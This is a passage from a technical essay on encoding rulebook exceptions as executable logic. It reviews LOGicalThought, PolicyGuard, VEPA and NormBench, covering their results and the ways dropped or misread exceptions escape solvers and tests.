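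None of these programs makes the assistant check whether the lab is empty. A developer can add this check by having the assistant run the program twice, once with the room marked as occupied and once as empty, and ask a person whenever the results differ. For an ordinary office, both runs release the lock, so the assistant can act at once. It would have to ask only about the labs in Schedule B.

### A language model that writes the program

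Translation by hand takes skilled labour, so researchers have tried using language models. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, judge whether a claim about a case follows from a set of rules. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model selects the clauses relevant to the claim.
2. It writes the rules and facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and breaks the claim into questions.
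3. It translates these into ErgoAI rules, facts, overrides and queries.
4. A script corrects common syntax errors. The system then discards whatever does not compile and runs the queries on the rest.
5. A language model reads the triples, the surviving program and the query results, and labels the claim as following from the text, contradicting it or neither.

The solver's output is therefore only advisory, and the language model makes the final decision. Step 4 can also lose an exception. If the line for clause 31 contained an error and the line for clause 12 did not, the remaining program would still be valid but would give the wrong answer for the empty lab.

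The test set contains 1,610 claims about confidentiality agreements, US tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. GPT-4o rewrote claims from existing datasets to make them harder, adding a negation, an "if" or an "unless". Nananukul and colleagues compared their method with four ordinary ways of prompting, using six models from 2024 and early 2025. Their method beat the best ordinary prompt in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and its average lead across all 24 was 2.9 percentage points. The smaller models gained most. On the confidentiality agreements, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 53.4% for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model but only from 70.1% to 70.2% for DeepSeek R1.

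Claims with "unless" benefited least from translation. Averaged over the models, their accuracy rose by at most 5.5 points on any dataset, compared with 13.2 for claims with "if", and it fell by 0.8 points on the agreements. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that translation helps with exceptions in particular.

Two of the programs printed in the paper contain serious errors that a solver would not flag. In the Dungeons & Dragons example, the claim is that a character "may end her move in an ally's space unless her Speed is 0". The selected rules forbid ending a move in any occupied space. The program omits this ban and instead includes the claim itself as a rule, allowing any creature with a speed above zero to end its move in such a space. In the tax example, the statute covers "a stepfather or stepmother", but the program tests for a sibling of a parent, meaning an uncle or aunt.

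### PolicyGuard: a solver that makes the decision

PolicyGuard, the contract-review system from Malik and colleagues, uses a solver to make the final decision. Before any review, a language model rewrites each company guideline as a precise condition for non-compliance and translates that condition into a logical formula. It also writes a true-or-false question for each statement in the formula. When an agreement is reviewed, the system retrieves passages for each rule, a language model uses them to answer the questions, and the solver Z3 evaluates the formula.

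One sample rule is meant to catch agreements that define confidential information too broadly. It flags an agreement if

$$(W \land \lnot M) \lor (O \land \lnot C) \lor X .$$

Here $W$ means that the definition covers written information, and $M$ means that written information must be marked confidential. $O$ means that the definition covers spoken information, and $C$ means that someone must confirm spoken information in writing. $X$ means that the agreement waives the marking requirement. The original rule did not mention a waiver, and the system added one while making the rule more precise. The addition is sensible, but it shows that this step can change a policy as well as clarify it.

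The formula's result also depends on the search. If the system fails to retrieve the clause that requires marking, the model will output "no" for the question about $M$, and the solver will flag the agreement even though it complies. Malik and colleagues note that the system has no separate way to represent missing evidence.

The next table shows how much of PolicyGuard's improvement over a plain GPT-4.1 prompt came from the solver. Every row uses GPT-4.1, and accuracy is in percent. The last column counts a decision as correct only if it was correct in all ten repeated runs.

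| Method | One run | All ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original guideline in the prompt | 76.1 | 69.1 |
| Original guideline and precise rule in the prompt | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4 | 92.1 |

Nearly half of the improvement came from stating the rule more precisely, which does not require a solver. The rest came from splitting the decision into small questions and combining the answers by formula. Most agreements complied with most guidelines, so a reviewer who always answered "compliant" would score 86.5%. Only PolicyGuard scored higher.

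The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. Averaged over the five agreements, 68% of the violations PolicyGuard flagged were real, compared with about 31% for a direct prompt. It found 81% of the real violations, compared with 78% for the best prompt on this measure. It therefore still missed about one violation in five, which is a serious weakness if the rules are meant to block an agent's actions.

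The gap narrowed when a stronger model worked from the original text. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the agreements, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.0% in the document tool Claude Cowork, while PolicyGuard scored 87.1% with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### VEPA: rules learned from feedback

The system in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with no rules and learns them from feedback on an agent's actions, rather than translating a written rulebook. A language model first converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of action, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. A rule consists of conditions on these fields and a decision to allow or refuse the action.

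After each round of feedback, a stronger language model proposes changes to the rules. A verifier rejects any set in which two rules with opposite decisions could apply to the same event. The system then searches for a set that corrects the observed errors without reversing earlier correct decisions. A verified rule takes effect only after enough feedback supports it.

Because rules may not overlap, an exception has to go into the conditions of the general rule. Clauses 12 and 31, for example, give opposite answers for lab 2.14, so the verifier would reject them as two separate rules. The general rule needs a condition such as "room not in {2.14, 2.15}" instead. This removes any doubt about which rule takes priority, but every new exception means editing the general rule.

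Missing facts cause the same problem here as in the hand-written programs. Nguyen and colleagues store a missing value as "unknown" and treat it like any other value. If a listed lab's occupancy is unknown, a rule to keep the lab locked when occupancy is "not in {occupied}" would therefore apply, and so would a rule to release the lock when occupancy is "not in {empty}". The verifier would detect the conflict if both rules were present, but with only one of them, the assistant would act on an assumption about whether the lab is occupied.

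#### How much evidence a rule needs

The system estimates each rule's error rate from the feedback on events that the rule covers. With $s$ supporting examples, no contradictions and a uniform prior, the median estimate of the error rate is

$$1 - 2^{-1/(s+1)} .$$

A rule takes effect when this is at most 5%, which requires 13 examples. One contradiction raises the number to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. This is a sensible protection against hasty rules, but a rare exception, which a written rulebook states before it first occurs, would take a long time to qualify. If one event in a thousand triggers the exception and half of all events receive feedback, as in the main experiments, it would need about 26,000 events.

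#### Results

The tests used 3,293 recorded examples of agent behaviour from three safety and security benchmarks. By the last round, VEPA's rules decided about 80% to 89% of new events, depending on the benchmark, and left the rest to a fallback. On the events that the rules decided, VEPA achieved a macro-averaged F1 of 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another, 0.02 and 0.09 above the best alternative. Nguyen and colleagues report that a combined system, with a language model handling the undecided events, also did best.

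The verifier seems to matter more than the other safeguards. On a mixture of the three benchmarks, removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13, while letting rules take effect without enough evidence lowered F1 by 0.03. The benchmarks label actions as safe or unsafe and do not single out exceptions, so the results do not measure how often VEPA learns an exception correctly.

### A tree format that exposes missing exceptions

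In NormBench's trees, Chen and colleagues write every exception into the general rule as an explicit exclusion, which lets software detect some omissions. If clauses 12, 31 and 47 were one provision, the tree would have three branches:

| Branch | Conditions | Excluded cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Alarm | Listed premises | Release |
| Exception | Alarm, listed premises | Someone known to be inside | No duty to release |
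| Counter-exception | Alarm, listed premises, someone known to be inside | None | Release |

If a model writes the exception branch but leaves "listed premises" out of the general rule's exclusions, a validator can report the mismatch. The branches also cannot conflict, because any case that meets the exception's condition is excluded from the general rule.

When exceptions overlap, Chen and colleagues allow a ranking only if the text states one, with a phrase such as "shall prevail". Otherwise the annotator marks the case as ambiguous. Annotators marked 198 cases as ambiguous, 120 of which involved overlapping exceptions or an unclear ranking.

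The validator can compare only what the model has marked. If the model fails to recognise clause 31 as an exception, the tree has neither an exception branch nor an exclusion, and the remaining branches are consistent, so the validator finds no error. Software could search the text for words like "unless" and require an exclusion for each, but it would miss the parenthesis that the nurse's tax case depends on, which contains no such word. Each NormBench tree also covers only one provision, while the clauses in the invented rulebook are separate provisions.

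#### Effect on answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether a tree derived from a statute helps a model answer legal questions. The model read the statute with or without the tree, then answered directly. The table gives percent accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of English legal tasks.

| Questions | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tree | DeepSeek-V3.2, tree | GPT-4o-mini, no tree | GPT-4o-mini, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
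| All | 37.8 | 42.0 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| Statute contains an exception | 28.1 | 28.7 | 48.4 | 38.2 |
| Exception is active in the case | 25.7 | 32.0 | 42.2 | 38.0 |

Where an exception was active, the tree raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 6.25 percentage points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 4.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that trees help when the answer depends on an exception but can distract a model when it does not. The DeepSeek figures fit this explanation, because the gain over all statutes with an exception was only half a point, so the tree probably made answers worse when the exception was present but inactive. A model may apply an exception too readily when it is spelled out, which was also a common error in SafePyramid.

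The GPT-4o-mini figures fit less well, because the tree still did harm where an exception was active. Those cases may also be skewed towards ones where a tree was useful, because DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model from the same company as the one that gained, chose them with the help of trees.

On LexEval, a Chinese benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions with exceptions rose from 38.9% to 50.0%. These scores match 7 and 9 correct answers out of 18, so the gain may amount to two questions. In all these tests, the model read the tree as extra text and no solver executed it, so the results do not show what would happen if software followed a correct tree exactly.

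### Exceptions that never reach the solver

A solver applies exactly the exceptions that the translator encoded. If the translator overlooks clause 31, the program still compiles and contains no contradictions, but it releases the lock on the empty lab at every alarm. VEPA's verifier would accept this program, because removing an exception can remove conflicts but not create them.

Translation still has an advantage over retrieval if someone translates the whole rulebook in advance. The translator reads clause 31 because it comes after clause 30, whether or not it resembles a question about fire alarms. LOGicalThought lacks this advantage because it selects clauses for each claim before translating them, so if the selection misses clause 31, the program will not contain it.

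A program that leaves out clause 31 is also wrong every time the exception matters, whereas a search might find the clause for one wording of the query and miss it for another. But someone only has to find and correct the program's error once.

Translators can also get a clause wrong without dropping it. The three programs for the invented rulebook agree whenever an alarm is sounding. When there is no alarm and someone is in an ordinary office, the version with negation as failure leaves the lock alone, but the ErgoAI and Catala versions release it. They follow clause 47 literally, and because it doesn't mention an alarm, they would leave every occupied office unlocked. The drafter almost certainly meant the clause to apply only during an alarm. A person reading the rulebook would assume this, but a programmer has to write the condition down.

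#### Vague terms

The US lockout standard exempts minor adjustments only if other measures give workers "effective protection". A program can represent this as a yes-or-no fact, but it cannot determine whether a particular guard is effective. A person has to make that judgement, or a language model does, as in PolicyGuard. The solver then guarantees that the conclusion follows from the judgement, even if the judgement is wrong.

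The wording of the condition determines what happens if nobody judges whether the guard is effective. Under negation as failure, an exemption that requires `effective(Guard)` fails without evidence, so the worker has to isolate the machine. If the exemption instead requires `not ineffective(Guard)`, it succeeds without evidence, and the worker may reach into a live machine. The two conditions sound almost the same in English, and choosing correctly between them requires knowing who has to prove what. The British Nationality Act specifies this with "unless the contrary is shown", but many company policies do not specify it.

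Chen and colleagues do not intend their trees to resolve open-ended standards of this kind, and recommend flagging the uncertainty or referring the case to a person. A rulebook with many such terms would therefore produce many referrals, even if its exceptions were perfectly encoded.

#### Expert time and amendments

The annotators spent about 232 hours producing the NormBench trees, or six minutes per provision, including second opinions on difficult cases. At that rate, a rulebook of 300 clauses would take about 30 hours. It would probably take longer, because the annotators started from a model's drafts, and someone would also have to connect clauses in different parts of the rulebook.

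Those drafts were least reliable for rules with exceptions. Overall, 40% needed no structural correction, compared with 25% for provisions with nested exceptions, 22% for those with cross-references and 18% for those with overlapping exceptions or an unclear ranking. Current models would do better, but experts should still start with the clauses that refer to other clauses.

Programmers must also translate each amendment into code. Adding lab 2.16 to Schedule B changes only one fact, but a new exception requires a new rule and a decision about its rank. A search index can include an amended clause within minutes, but a program enforces the old rule until someone updates it. Catala makes the affected code easier to find, because programmers write each piece of code next to the legal text it implements.

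VEPA would adapt slowly to an amended rule because it evaluates the rule against all the feedback it has received. Ten examples labelled under the old policy would count as contradictions, and the new rule would need about 200 supporting examples to outweigh them. After each amendment, the developer would have to remove the outdated feedback by hand.

### Inspecting and testing the code

Advocates of executable rules reply that people can inspect and test code, whereas nobody can read an embedding to learn which exceptions a search will miss. For example, when Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko worked with lawyers to write the rules for French family benefits in Catala, they found an error in the government's software. Anyone who compares a few lines of code with the source text can also see the two mistakes in the LOGicalThought programs.

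Malik and colleagues describe three corrections to PolicyGuard. In the first, reviewers reworded a question about whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", because the policy contained no such requirement. In the second, the model had answered the questions correctly but the formula combined the answers wrongly, so reviewers simplified the formula and tested it on several kinds of clause. In the third, the rule worked as intended but lawyers decided that the particular agreement needed no change, so they recorded an exception for that agreement instead of changing the rule. Each correction left the other rules untouched, which is much harder to guarantee when someone edits a long prompt.

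All three cases, however, concern unwanted warnings. A reviewer can see a false warning and trace its cause, but nobody has a reason to look for a violation that the system misses. PolicyGuard's routine tests have a related gap. For each rule, the developers wrote one non-compliant passage and checked that the rule flagged it. A similar test of clause 12 would sound the alarm in an ordinary office and check that the lock opens, and the program would pass whether or not it included clause 31.

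Each exception therefore needs at least two tests, one case in which it applies and a similar one in which it does not. The invented rulebook is easy to test completely because its three yes-or-no facts (alarm, listed, inside) give only eight combinations. Running the three programs on all eight shows that they disagree about clause 47 in the two combinations where someone is inside and no alarm is sounding. Twenty such facts would give more than a million combinations. A computer could still run them all, but people could check only some of the results.

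ErgoAI can also enforce a general requirement after every update. A developer could require that no lock stay shut during an alarm when someone is known to be inside. If an amendment accidentally removed clause 47, ErgoAI could then issue a warning or undo the change.

Such tests and requirements cover only what their writer knows about, so a translator who overlooked clause 31 would not write a test for it either. A simple precaution is to label every rule in the program with its source clause, as LOGicalThought's instructions require, and then list the clauses that have no rule. The list would show that clause 31 was missing, but it would not reveal a clause that the translator had misread.

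A second, independent translation of a rulebook can catch misreadings. If the two translations give different answers for the same case, one of them has probably missed or misread an exception, and a person can check the text to see which. As a check on NormBench, trained annotators built 100 trees without a model's draft, and these closely matched the structure of the released trees, with an attachment score of 0.97.
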